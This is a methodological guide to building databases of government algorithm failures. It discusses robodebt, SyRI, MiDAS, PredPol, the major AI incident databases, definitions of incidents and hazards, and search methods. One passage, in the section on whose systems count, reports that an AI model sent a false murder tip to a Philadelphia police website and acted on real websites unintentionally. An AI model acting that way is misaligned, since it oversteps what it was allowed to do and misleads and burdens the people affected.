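# How to compile a database of public-sector algorithm failures, and what it can show

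## What these databases are and where they came from

A database of public-sector algorithm failures lists cases in which a government's automated system harmed people or the government abandoned it. Researchers, campaign groups and international bodies compile these lists, mostly from news reports, court rulings and official reviews. The lists cover automated decision systems, which help or replace human decision-making. Some of these systems follow rules that officials or contractors wrote by hand. Others use machine learning, where software derives its rules from past data. People whose benefits stop or whose visas do not arrive usually cannot tell which kind of system was used, and often do not know that one was used at all.

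Welfare agencies use these systems to look for fraud and overpayment. Australia's online compliance system, better known as robodebt, ran from 2016 to 2019. It spread a claimant's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and treated a gap between that figure and the income the claimant had reported as a possible debt. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore get a bill for money they did not owe, and they had to prove the bill wrong. Police forces use automated systems to predict where crime will happen, as the Los Angeles Police Department did with PredPol, or how likely an arrested person is to reoffend, as Durham police in England did with their Harm Assessment Risk Tool. Child protection agencies in Illinois and in the London borough of Hackney tried models meant to identify children or families at risk. The UK Home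 Office had a system that ranked visa applications.

There is no single test for calling such a system a failure. A Dutch court found in 2020 that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud using a system named MiDAS before it stopped the automated assessments. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was testing, after inviting an outside review, and no one had to show that the program had harmed anybody. "Failure" therefore covers both harm and abandonment, which often don't occur together. Robodebt did damage for nearly four years before the government ended it, and some American cities banned facial recognition that their police may never have used.

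Compilers therefore need more exact terms. An incident is an event in which an automated system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm (each database words this differently, and some include only events in which harm actually occurred). A hazard is a situation in which a system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as when an agency is about to switch on a fraud model with a known error. A withdrawal is a decision to stop building or using a system, including cancellation, quiet abandonment and a pause that becomes permanent. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system on people, and the developer is the organization that built it. For example, the Los Angeles police department was PredPol's deployer, and the company that sold it was the developer.

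Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of systems in use, decisions made or people assessed. To turn a count of failures into a rate, one divides it by a measure of exposure, called the denominator. US road-safety statistics have both the count and the denominator, since the government records every fatal crash on public roads and can divide the deaths by the miles Americans drove. Suppose one benefits agency screened a million claimants and has forty wrongful fraud accusations on record, while its neighbour screened two hundred and has four. The neighbour has fewer recorded accusations but a much higher rate. Governments seldom publish how many systems they run or how many people those systems assess, so most lists of algorithm failures are counts without a denominator.

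### Earlier catalogues of failure

The practice of cataloguing failures comes from industries where failures kill people. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings in a database. NASA runs a companion scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers and mechanics voluntarily report mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts merge several reports of one event into a single record. They also warn that the reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or establish a stable trend, though people regularly use AI incident databases for these purposes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a similar catalogue for AI agents, repeats NASA's warning.

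The practice of numbering entries came from software security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE started in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number so that vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A flaw can get a number whether or not anyone has exploited it, so CVE entries are closer to hazards than to incidents.

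Computing also had its own, looser tradition. From 1985 the computer scientist Peter Neumann moderated the RISKS Forum, an internet digest to which readers sent accounts of computer-related accidents and near-accidents. He kept a running index of the cases, with a line or so on each, ranging from fatal radiation overdoses to absurd utility bills. The index depended on what readers happened to notice, and in that respect today's AI databases descend more from it than from aviation's tradition.

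The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, first published the Data Harm Record in 2017 as a running collection of documented harms from the use of people's data. The Record starts with the people whom a data system misjudged, exposed or shut out, whereas an air-crash investigation starts with the machine and why it broke. It can therefore include a system that worked exactly as its owner intended, which a catalogue of malfunctions would leave out.

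### The three general databases

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls the reasoning that aviation and nuclear power systematically collect records of their failures, that AI was already causing harm, and that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because there was no shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, helped start the project. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), AIID's identifiers were inspired by CVE and the aviation accident database.

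The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public reports, mostly press articles, which its editors group under numbered incidents. *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced the database, explains that it keeps several reports per incident because the events are often technically or socially complex and different reports offer different perspectives. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives figures from an MIT tracker showing 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. Atherton (2026), the database's lead editor, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July. The database is a small operation for its influence. Its contributors' page credits Atherton alone with 902 new incidents and all anonymous submitters together with 156.

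Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in June 2019 as a private project for understanding reputational risk, the damage that a bad AI story does to an organisation's name. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools, it has since become an open, public-interest initiative. Its origin helps to explain why it includes controversies, since a system can cause a scandal without clearly injuring anyone. It also covers plain automation, which matters for government cases because a system like robodebt can do harm without machine learning. The spreadsheet lists each entry's country, sector, operator and purpose, among other fields, but AIAAIC reserves its data on impacts for premium members.

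AIAAIC's current size is harder to state. An old description on the blog beSpacific gives "1,000+ entries". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled AIID and AIAAIC in September 2026 and counted 2,872 separate incidents since 2016. Subtracting AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents suggests that about 1,200 were only in AIAAIC, but this estimate is rough because the pooled count leaves out older incidents. The paper also found a problem for anyone who merges these sources. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, roughly whoever uses a system under their own authority, but AIID's deployer field follows a different rule. In one case, AIID's editors listed the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta.

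The largest of the three databases is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An OECD expert group started it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, to give policymakers evidence in near real time. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page dates its first phase to 2023. Software gathers clusters of news articles about AI, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that AIM probably covers only a subset of what happens and that the organisation does not independently verify the articles.

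In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, more than ten times AIID's total. The comparison favours AIM because its total includes hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries were hazards earlier in the year. Entries dated 1 December include the arrest of an Indiana state trooper on charges of misusing a licence-plate reader, which belongs in any list of public-sector failures, but also a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could collapse global asset values. After Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's records for harm that had occurred and excluded duplicates of AIID and AIAAIC cases from its count, 6,129 incidents remained.

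None of the three databases specialises in government, and they can contain few public-sector cases. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 incidents, while public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions together formed a theme with eight. One of those eight was the chat platform Discord banning its own users by mistake. A few government cases appear under other themes, such as a South African white paper with fictitious references. Atherton cautions that the groupings reflect what the editors were researching at the time and do not measure how often harms occur. Nobody could reconstruct the record of automated government from a source with this mix of incidents.

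### The list of cancelled government systems

The main source for withdrawals is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab with review and support from the charitable foundation Carnegie UK. It used experts' tips and keyword searches to find 61 automated decision systems that government bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

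| How the 61 systems divide | Number |
|---|---|
| **By region** | |
| North America | 33 |
| Europe outside the UK | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 10 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 7 |
| **By area of service** | |
| Justice (policing and law) | 32 |
| Welfare and benefits | 12 |
| Child protection | 5 |
| Education | 4 |
| Immigration | 3 |
| Finance | 2 |
| Border control, smart city, health | 1 each |
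| **By stage at which they stopped** | |
| Development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation or use | 31 |
| Pre-emptive ban or moratorium | 18 |

Many of the cases in this table involve facial recognition. Of the 32 justice cases, 16 are government agencies giving up the technology, and another is the company Clearview AI ceasing to offer its face-matching service in Canada. Many of the 18 pre-emptive cases are also bans or moratoriums on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be mislabelled, since officers could have tried the technology through an outside supplier before the ban. Banning a system that a city never used is different from ending one already in use, such as robodebt. Without the 18, 43 systems remain that somebody had at least begun to investigate or develop, and 31 of those, or 72 per cent, had been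 used on real people before they stopped. Redden and colleagues' statement that half of the cancellations came after implementation therefore understates how often these systems went into use.

More than half the cases come from North America, but that does not show that governments there fail more often. The study has no figure for how many systems each region was running, and thirteen American cities that banned facial recognition make up a good part of the total. The study says that without government registries it is difficult to identify patterns with certainty.

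Twelve longer case studies accompany the list, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, chosen so that similar services in different countries could be compared. The fraud cases are robodebt, SyRI, MiDAS and the risk-based verification systems that several British local authorities used on benefit claims. For the case studies, the team gathered legal documents, audits and press coverage and interviewed 23 people. They wanted to interview two or three people with direct experience of each system, but in some cases they struggled to find anyone willing and relied on published material instead.

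The study's primary research ran from February to September 2020, and analysis and drafting continued until January 2022. Carnegie UK published the report, which attributes its delays to the pandemic, on 21 September 2022. The research ended too early to include systems that councils dropped in 2021 or the government chatbots that followed ChatGPT. The study remains useful as a careful survey of what outsiders could find in 2020, but it cannot show how many systems governments are withdrawing now.

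### Two purposes

People keep these lists to prevent repeat failures and to hold institutions to account. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, a review of four of the AI databases, identifies learning from mistakes as their primary stated objective. Redden and colleagues want both prevention and accountability, and recommend that any agency planning a new system examine how similar ones failed elsewhere and explain publicly what it is doing about those failures.

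A database built for learning needs candour from insiders, because they know when a threshold was wrong or a data feed had broken. Aviation gets candid reports by not blaming the people who make them. NASA removes names from the reports it receives, and the reporter usually loses nothing by describing a near miss. McGregor argues that AI needs the same blameless culture and does not have it. A company that records the harms its AI causes may create evidence for people who sue it, and this fear has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports instead and avoid the word "incident". Securities filings give some idea of how little companies disclose voluntarily. Among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities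 regulator, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent.

A database meant to hold agencies accountable needs nearly the opposite kind of record. It needs the name of the agency, the number of people affected, and the date officials first heard that something was wrong. Redden and colleagues would ask governments, among other things, how long a system stayed in place after people had raised concerns and what it took to stop it. No one can answer these questions from an anonymised file. The evidence must also be stronger, since a named agency can dispute the entry.

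The conflict extends to the definition of a case. AIID's site tells contributors to submit an event even if they are unsure it qualifies. This is sensible for a collection meant to teach, because a doubtful near miss takes an editor some time but may hold a lesson. A legal duty to report has to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act ties its reporting deadlines to a "serious incident", which excludes near misses. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. Safety-critical industries have tried to collect reports of both serious incidents and near misses by running separate channels. For that reason, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on the reporting schemes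 of nine such industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary reporting as distinct design choices.

Compilers of public-sector lists rarely have a confidential channel into government, so they work from what journalists, litigants, auditors and campaigners have made public. These sources are better at establishing who was responsible than which line of code or missing check produced the error. A compiler who also wants the list to help engineers will have to seek out technical documents for each case, and many of the technical fields will probably stay empty.

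## Deciding what counts as a case

A compiler has to make four choices before searching: which kinds of systems to include, whose systems to include, what must have happened, and what each row of the database represents. Depending on the last choice, one scandal can fill one row or tens of thousands. AI has no equivalent to the clear definitions of an accident that aviation investigators start from. According to the criteria page of the AI Incident Database (AIID), its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

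### Which systems

Redden and colleagues accepted any automated decision system for their list of cancelled government systems, whatever technique it used, so robodebt clearly qualifies. The OECD's definition of an AI system is narrower, requiring the machine to infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Robodebt's software inferred nothing in the ordinary sense of the word, because officials had chosen its income-averaging formula.

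AIID falls somewhere between the two. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define AI by capabilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification and perception. Averaging an income does not obviously belong in that group. But they also allow the "system" to include the rules, databases and staff around the AI, and AIID does have an entry for robodebt. AIAAIC avoids the problem because its repository's front sheet names algorithms and automation alongside AI.

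The OECD's monitor also filters stories before anyone applies its definition. Its software retrieves only news events that a commercial service, Event Registry, has tagged with AI-related concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. If reporters describe a welfare system as a computer program, the story may never reach the classifier.

The broad definition is better for a public-sector list, because a wrong debt notice does the same damage whether a formula or a neural network produced it. It still needs a lower limit, or every crashed benefits website would count as a case. One workable limit is to include only systems that produce a score, flag, ranking or decision about a particular person, household or place. Some systems are still hard to classify. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, made no decision about anyone, but the state-owned company prosecuted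 hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that Horizon had wrongly shown. A compiler could defend including or excluding Horizon, and should record the choice and the reason for it.

### Whose systems

Restricting the list to government deployers keeps the cases reasonably comparable. Public agencies answer to courts, auditors and, in many countries, freedom-of-information law, so a compiler has some chance of finding out what happened. Online platforms make far more automated decisions and seldom have to explain them. A compiler who wants to include both can record the type of deployer in a separate field and publish separate totals, because a combined total would mostly depend on how many platform stories the compiler had time to enter.

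Contractors make it harder to decide which systems count as public-sector. Government bodies built some of the 61 cancelled systems themselves, bought others and outsourced the rest. AIID's definition of a deployer helps because it covers anyone who selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system. A council that hires a company to score benefit claims is therefore still a deployer.

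Public bodies also appear in these databases as victims. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a law firm whose bankruptcy motion contained AI-generated errors. The firm used the AI, but the federal court that received the motion can be listed as a harmed party. Anyone who searches AIID for "courts" to study automated justice will therefore find many cases of mistakes made by lawyers.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*.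 A keyword search for "AI" and "police" would find this case, but it does not belong in a list of government failures because the police only received the tip and had deployed nothing.

### Which events

The three general databases use noticeably different tests for what must have happened.

| | What qualifies | A near miss | A danger with no event yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Incident | Issue |
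| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four listed groups of harm | Hazard | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy driven by or relating to AI, algorithms or automation | Can enter as a controversy | Can enter as an issue |

AIID requires only an allegation. Its editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true, and they add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to the titles. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition, which requires that the harm actually happened. The two standards differ less in practice, because the OECD's software applies its definition to unverified news articles.

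AIAAIC has the loosest test. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include AIAAIC's founder, describes harms as remote from any single decision as data centres using up a community's water. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), AIAAIC's repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. Quoting the combined total as the number of harmful events therefore overstates that number by about two-fifths, even if every incident involved harm.

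Under AIID's current rules, an editor checks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports all this. To judge causation, the editor applies a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause. A conventional security lapse that exposes staff data collected for a company's AI program does not qualify, because the AI program was only the reason the company had collected the data.

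For a case to count as a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor count a dangerous robot that a nearby worker switches off, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down. This distinction is awkward for government cases, because many agencies say that a caseworker reviews every fraud flag before anything happens to the claimant. If that reviewer catches a false flag, a safeguard has worked as designed and AIID would normally record no incident. If the claimant's lawyer gets the penalty cancelled the day before it takes effect, the case is a near harm. A compiler who wants to learn how often human review works should probably record both.

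The three databases could each classify the Philadelphia tip differently. Claude did not do the screening that stopped the tip, so it is an incident under AIID's rules if an editor accepts that a false murder tip could readily have sent detectives after the wrong person. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so the OECD's monitor should record a hazard, unless its language model classifies the wasted police time as harm. AIAAIC's editors would not need to make either judgement, because a police force's public complaint about an AI company is a controversy about AI. The tip adds one to each database's total, whether it is recorded as an incident, a hazard or a controversy.

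### Incidents, issues and variants

AIID originally had no category for dangers. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the launch, the review queue was full of reports that described something worrying but no harm event. The editors created a category for these reports called the issue, an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. One report in the queue, for example, reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges. In a blog post on the change, the editors wrote that this was not an incident because "the inevitable harm event has not happened yet".

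Their main example was the facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports about it, and none named a person whom the software had misidentified. The editors could wait for a known misidentification, or they could treat the surveillance itself as a harm to privacy and equal treatment. But that harm might fail the but-for test, since Palestinians might argue that human guards would impose much the same harm without the cameras. The editors classified the reports as issues, which kept them in the database without settling the argument.

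The OECD's definition makes rights cases easier to include. Perset and Aranda list violations of human rights as harms, alongside injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The court's ruling against SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, is therefore enough to meet their definition, and a compiler doesn't have to find a family the system wrongly accused. This matters a good deal for government systems, because courts often rule on whether a scheme is lawful without counting the people it hurt.

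Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected the OECD's term "hazard" to prevail and planned to align AIID's "issues" with it. AIID's October 2026 rules still use "issue". Renaming the category would not make the two databases comparable, because AIID would still count near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts them as hazards.

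The third category, the variant, covers repeated incidents. If the checkpoint software misidentifies a hundred people, researching each case separately would take up most of an editor's time. McGregor and colleagues proposed writing up the first case as an incident and attaching later ones as variants if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Each variant would get a number after a dot, so the seventh variant of incident 101 would be AIID:101.7. The current rules require "substantially similar" causes and harms. They also let editors open a separate incident when a repeat has its own historical importance or drew its own official response, so the number of incidents depends partly on what an editor finds distinctive.

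### Harm and withdrawal

None of these tests covers a government that simply stops using a system. AIID treats suspending a system as a response to an incident, like removing content or securing hacked accounts, and adds it to the incident's record. It therefore has no place to record a withdrawal that followed no harm. A compiler of public-sector failures needs to record harm and withdrawal separately, which gives four combinations.

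| | Withdrawn | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm documented** | Robodebt; Michigan's automated fraud findings | Facial recognition in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 and still use the technology under tighter rules |
| **No harm documented** | PRECOBS; Amsterdam's Smart Check; bans on systems that a city never used | An unknown number of systems |

Incident databases cover the top row, so they would miss PRECOBS. The 61-system study covers cancelled systems, in the left-hand column, so it would miss Detroit. Robodebt belongs in both. Nobody lists the systems in the bottom right-hand cell as cases, and counting them would require a good public register.

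Amsterdam's Smart Check is a recent example of a system that a government stopped after a planned test. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published its history in 2025. The city wanted a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation, and it worked hard to avoid the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. When its team found that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, they adjusted the training data. The city dropped the model after a live pilot in 2023, in which it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead and was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications.

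This is roughly what one would want a government to do with a model that doesn't work. If the case is listed with robodebt under a heading like "failed systems", a city that tests a model and stops looks as bad as one that never tests. It may look worse, since a city that never tests has nothing to report. Redden and colleagues make a similar point about PRECOBS, software that forecast burglaries from recent break-ins nearby, and recommend Baden-Württemberg's outside review as good practice.

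A pilot can still harm people. Smart Check scored real applicants, and anyone it wrongly flagged could face an investigation. AIID's rules exclude errors confined to testing, but they count a government decision as an incident once it subjects an identifiable group to a consequential investigation. An editor could therefore open an incident for the applicants the pilot wrongly flagged, but not for errors the team found while testing the model on old files. This is why the table has "no harm documented" rather than "no harm".

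It can also be hard to say when a pilot ends and use begins. Redden and colleagues write that the state trialled PRECOBS and decided not to implement it, but in their list of case studies they write that the state "stops using" it, and they give the dates 2015 to 2019. Four years is long for a trial, and the police were patrolling real streets during it. A compiler could count a pilot as use once it passes a time limit, or once its results affect anyone outside the agency. The second rule is better because agencies can call a system a pilot for as long as they like.

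Withdrawal is also a poor sign of how serious the harm was. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both ran for years while reviews, press coverage and legal challenges made the damage plain. With separate fields for the first documented harm, the first official warning and the date the system was stopped, rather than only a cancellation date, the database would show how long each agency waited to act.

### What one row stands for

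A row can stand for a product, a deployment, a decision to stop or a harmed person, and the choice changes the totals. PredPol, crime-forecasting software that one company sold to many American police forces, is one case if each row is a product but many if each row is a deployment. In 2021 the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo analysed its forecasts for 38 jurisdictions. A count of decisions to stop would include Los Angeles, which gave up PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, which banned predictive policing the same year, but not the forces that carried on. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud, would fill far more rows if each row were a harmed person than if each were a product.

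| If one row is... | PredPol | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| a product | 1 | 1 |
| a deployment | at least 38 | 1 |
| a decision to stop | 1 for each force that dropped it | 1, if anyone can date it |
| a harmed person | unknown | tens of thousands |

Existing lists mix these units. In the case studies by Redden and colleagues, one entry covers both PredPol and LASER, a separate Los Angeles police program that ended two years earlier. Another covers several British local authorities that each dropped risk-based verification. The 61 systems also include city councils' bans and the decision of a vendor, Clearview AI, to leave Canada. Redden and colleagues are open about this, but their total of 61 combines different kinds of things.

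Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch scandal to illustrate two of the four problems that they say recur in editing AIID. The first is dating an incident. It is unclear when the tax authority began using the faulty algorithm in its decisions, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, because families were left with crushing debts and many children went into foster care. Under AIID's rules, editors should now date an ongoing case from the first documented harm, and use the date of a lawsuit or news report only when they can't establish an earlier one. The tax authority began using its risk model in 2013, but AIID still dates the scandal to 2018, so a chart of incidents by year puts all of it in 2018.

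The second problem is how many cases to count, since the editors could treat the scandal as one event or each family's ordeal as its own. AIID has one record. Thousands of variants would be possible in principle, but public sources rarely describe families individually, and naming them could do further harm. One record with a field for the number of people affected is a sensible compromise, although a count of records then gives the scandal the same weight as Philadelphia's one spam message.

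PredPol illustrates the third problem, harm that appears only in the aggregate. Residents may never learn that a forecast brought a patrol car to their block. The Markup and Gizmodo found that the software sent police disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but they could not generally identify which arrests would not have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues report that AIID chose to index society-wide harms such as YouTube's recommendation of election-fraud videos. The 2026 rules are stricter, and a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it now counts as an issue rather than an incident. Compilers who follow them will record wrongful arrests but miss much of what critics of predictive policing object to.

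The fourth problem is that some facts cannot be known. In the Dutch case, the algorithm chose many of the families for scrutiny, but officials then applied harsh repayment rules, sometimes demanding years of benefits back over small errors. Nobody can know which families would have escaped if the algorithm had not been used. Paeth and colleagues conclude that compilers have to accept this kind of uncertainty and record it, as their counterparts in aviation and cybersecurity do. The database therefore needs a field for how strongly the sources connect the system to the harm, instead of a yes or no.

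The best basic unit is probably the deployment, meaning one system that one public body uses for one purpose. Agencies usually decide whether to start or stop using a system at that level, and a register that lists systems by agency can supply a matching denominator for failure rates. Each deployment's entry can then list harms, warnings and stops as dated events. If the entry also names the software and its developer, users can still search by product.

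This structure can record systems that stop and come back. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, and in 2022 the council allowed it again for violent crimes. A record of the deployment would include both dates and show a pause, while a list of decisions to stop would include only the ban and give the compiler no reason to look further. A pause counts as a withdrawal only once it has become permanent, so the compiler has to check again, perhaps after two years, and should label the system "paused" until then.

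Renaming causes the opposite error, making a system seem to have disappeared. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 another policing company, SoundThinking, took on parts of its technology and staff. A list of product names would show PredPol as discontinued. The definition of a case should also include the system's purpose. Michigan's agency stopped using MiDAS to make fraud findings automatically but kept the software for other work, so a row that stood for the product would show no withdrawal.

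Even with a clear unit, the same event can enter twice. Under AIID's rules, a later lawsuit, recall or apology belongs to the original incident, but editors may keep one record for a long campaign and another for a notable event within it, so a simple count can include that event twice. The OECD's monitor handles slow scandals less well. Its software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A second step merges events with similar summaries, but news of a court settlement or public inquiry, which Robodebt produced for years, may not look much like the original story.

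### How the rule changes the numbers

The 61-system study gives the stage at which each system stopped, so readers can recount the list under different rules. The relevant figure here is the share of systems that had gone into use before somebody stopped them.

| Rule | Systems | Stopped after use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the list | 61 | 31 | 51% |
| Leave out the 18 pre-emptive bans | 43 | 31 | 72% |
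| Leave out the bans and the 3 systems still in development | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| Keep the bans, but assume police were already using the technology | 61 | 49 | 80% |
| Leave out the bans and treat the 9 pilots as use | 43 | 40 | 93% |

The first row suggests that governments catch about half of these systems in time, but the bans inflate that figure. A fairer estimate is that 72 per cent are not caught in time. Redden and colleagues could not rule out that police had tried the technology before it was banned. If police had done so everywhere it was banned, the share rises to 80 per cent (fourth row). The last row is an upper limit, because some of the nine pilots may never have been used on a real case.

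Other findings change as well. If the thirteen American cities that banned facial recognition are all among the 18 pre-emptive cases, leaving out those 18 cuts North America's share of the list from 54 per cent to at most 47 per cent. The study lists legal action as a partial cause of 19 cancellations, but in nine of them the legal action was a city council banning facial recognition or predictive policing, not someone suing an agency. Anyone studying whether lawsuits stop harmful systems would start from the other ten.

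## Finding the cases

A search is repeatable only if the compiler records it while doing it. Someone else should be able to run the same searches from the record and see why their list differs. Two running documents are enough: a search log with a row for each search, and a candidate log with a row for each possible case, including those the compiler rejects.

Each row of the search log records the date, the place searched, the exact query, the language, the period covered, the number of results and how many of them the compiler read. A typical entry might list a newspaper archive, English articles from 2015 to 2026, 640 results, 38 articles opened and five candidates. If the compiler stopped after the first 200 results, the compiler should note that in the log, because search engines rank results by relevance and the ranking changes from month to month.

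A workable query combines words for the technology, a public body and problems. Reporters often don't write "algorithm". A story about robodebt may mention only data matching or automated debt notices, and a council that drops a system may announce that it has "reviewed its approach". To test the query, the compiler can check whether it finds ten cases already known from other sources. If it misses three, the compiler should add more words and keep both versions of the query in the log.

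The candidate log records the system, the agency, the decision to include or reject the case, and the rule behind that decision. It should also link to an archived copy of each page, since agencies sometimes take pages down when they drop a system. If a court search and an expert turned up the same case, the log should name both sources, because that overlap later helps estimate how many cases nobody found.

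### Where to look

| Source | What it finds | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| News searches | Scandals, protests, bans | Archive subscriptions; days of reading in each language | Quiet withdrawals |
| Incident databases | Ready-made leads with links | A few hours | Most of what the news misses |
| Expert contacts | Local cases, including unannounced withdrawals | Weeks of emails and calls | Places where the compiler knows nobody |
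| Court judgments | Facts that both sides had a chance to contest | Legal knowledge and long reading | Disputes that end before a ruling |
| Audit and ombudsman reports | Error rates, dates, internal warnings | A separate search of each body's website | Systems that no reviewer chose to examine |
| Parliamentary inquiries | Testimony from claimants, staff and ministers | Sometimes hundreds of submissions | Failures that never became political |
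| Procurement records | Suppliers, prices, contract dates | Vague descriptions that need checking by hand | Systems an agency built itself; any sign of harm |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Unpublished reviews and decisions to stop | A month or more per request, and refusals | Exempt bodies; anything nobody wrote down |

Compilers usually search the news first because it has the broadest coverage. Redden and colleagues found that in many of their 61 cases the press had revealed a trial or a working system that few people knew about. News coverage also leads to other sources, such as the joint investigation that Canada's privacy commissioners opened after media reports about Clearview AI.

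Existing incident databases are quick to search but add less than their size suggests, because they draw on the same news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The paper accepts that relying on the media makes AIID a poor source on how systems failed in practice, but finds it useful for tracing how developers, deployers and lawmakers respond. AIID tags some public responses, and a compiler can follow the tags to an agency's own statement.

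Court records are better evidence but leave out many disputes. A search of Dutch judgments will turn up SyRI, because a court ruled on it. The British Home Office's visa-ranking system is harder to find this way, because the department dropped it in August 2020 before the court could rule on a challenge by campaigners. Compilers therefore need to look at claims and settlements as well as judgments, and campaign groups' websites are often the easiest place to find them.

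Reports by official reviewers mostly add information about cases that a news search has already found. Redden and colleagues attribute 12 of the 61 cancellations partly to critical government reviews, and nearly all of those systems had also received critical press coverage. The reviewers included the Los Angeles police department's inspector general, Poland's audit office and the Belgian body that supervises police information, which looked into facial recognition at an airport. Five of the 12 cases were in Canada, which may mean only that Canadian reviewers are active.

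Procurement records and freedom-of-information requests are the main ways to find systems that never made the news. A contract notice can show that a council bought a fraud-scoring tool in 2019 and let the contract lapse in 2022, but the compiler has to ask whether the council gave up on scoring or changed supplier. In the United Kingdom, an authority normally has 20 working days to answer, and a council can refuse if finding the information would cost it more than £450, which the rules treat as 18 hours of work. A request for "all documents about algorithms" will probably exceed that limit, so it is better to ask which systems for scoring benefit claims the council has stopped using since 2018, and when and why it stopped. The log should also record refusals and replies of "no information held", so that nobody mistakes them for evidence that the council had no such system.

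### Asking people who know

Redden and colleagues relied heavily on personal contacts to find cancelled systems. They emailed researchers and civil society organisations, and talked with them informally, to ask about paused or cancelled systems in their own countries. They also ran keyword searches of the media, government documents and organisations' websites. They then wrote a short account of why each system had stopped, drew up a list of reasons from those accounts and counted how often each reason appeared, allowing more than one per system.

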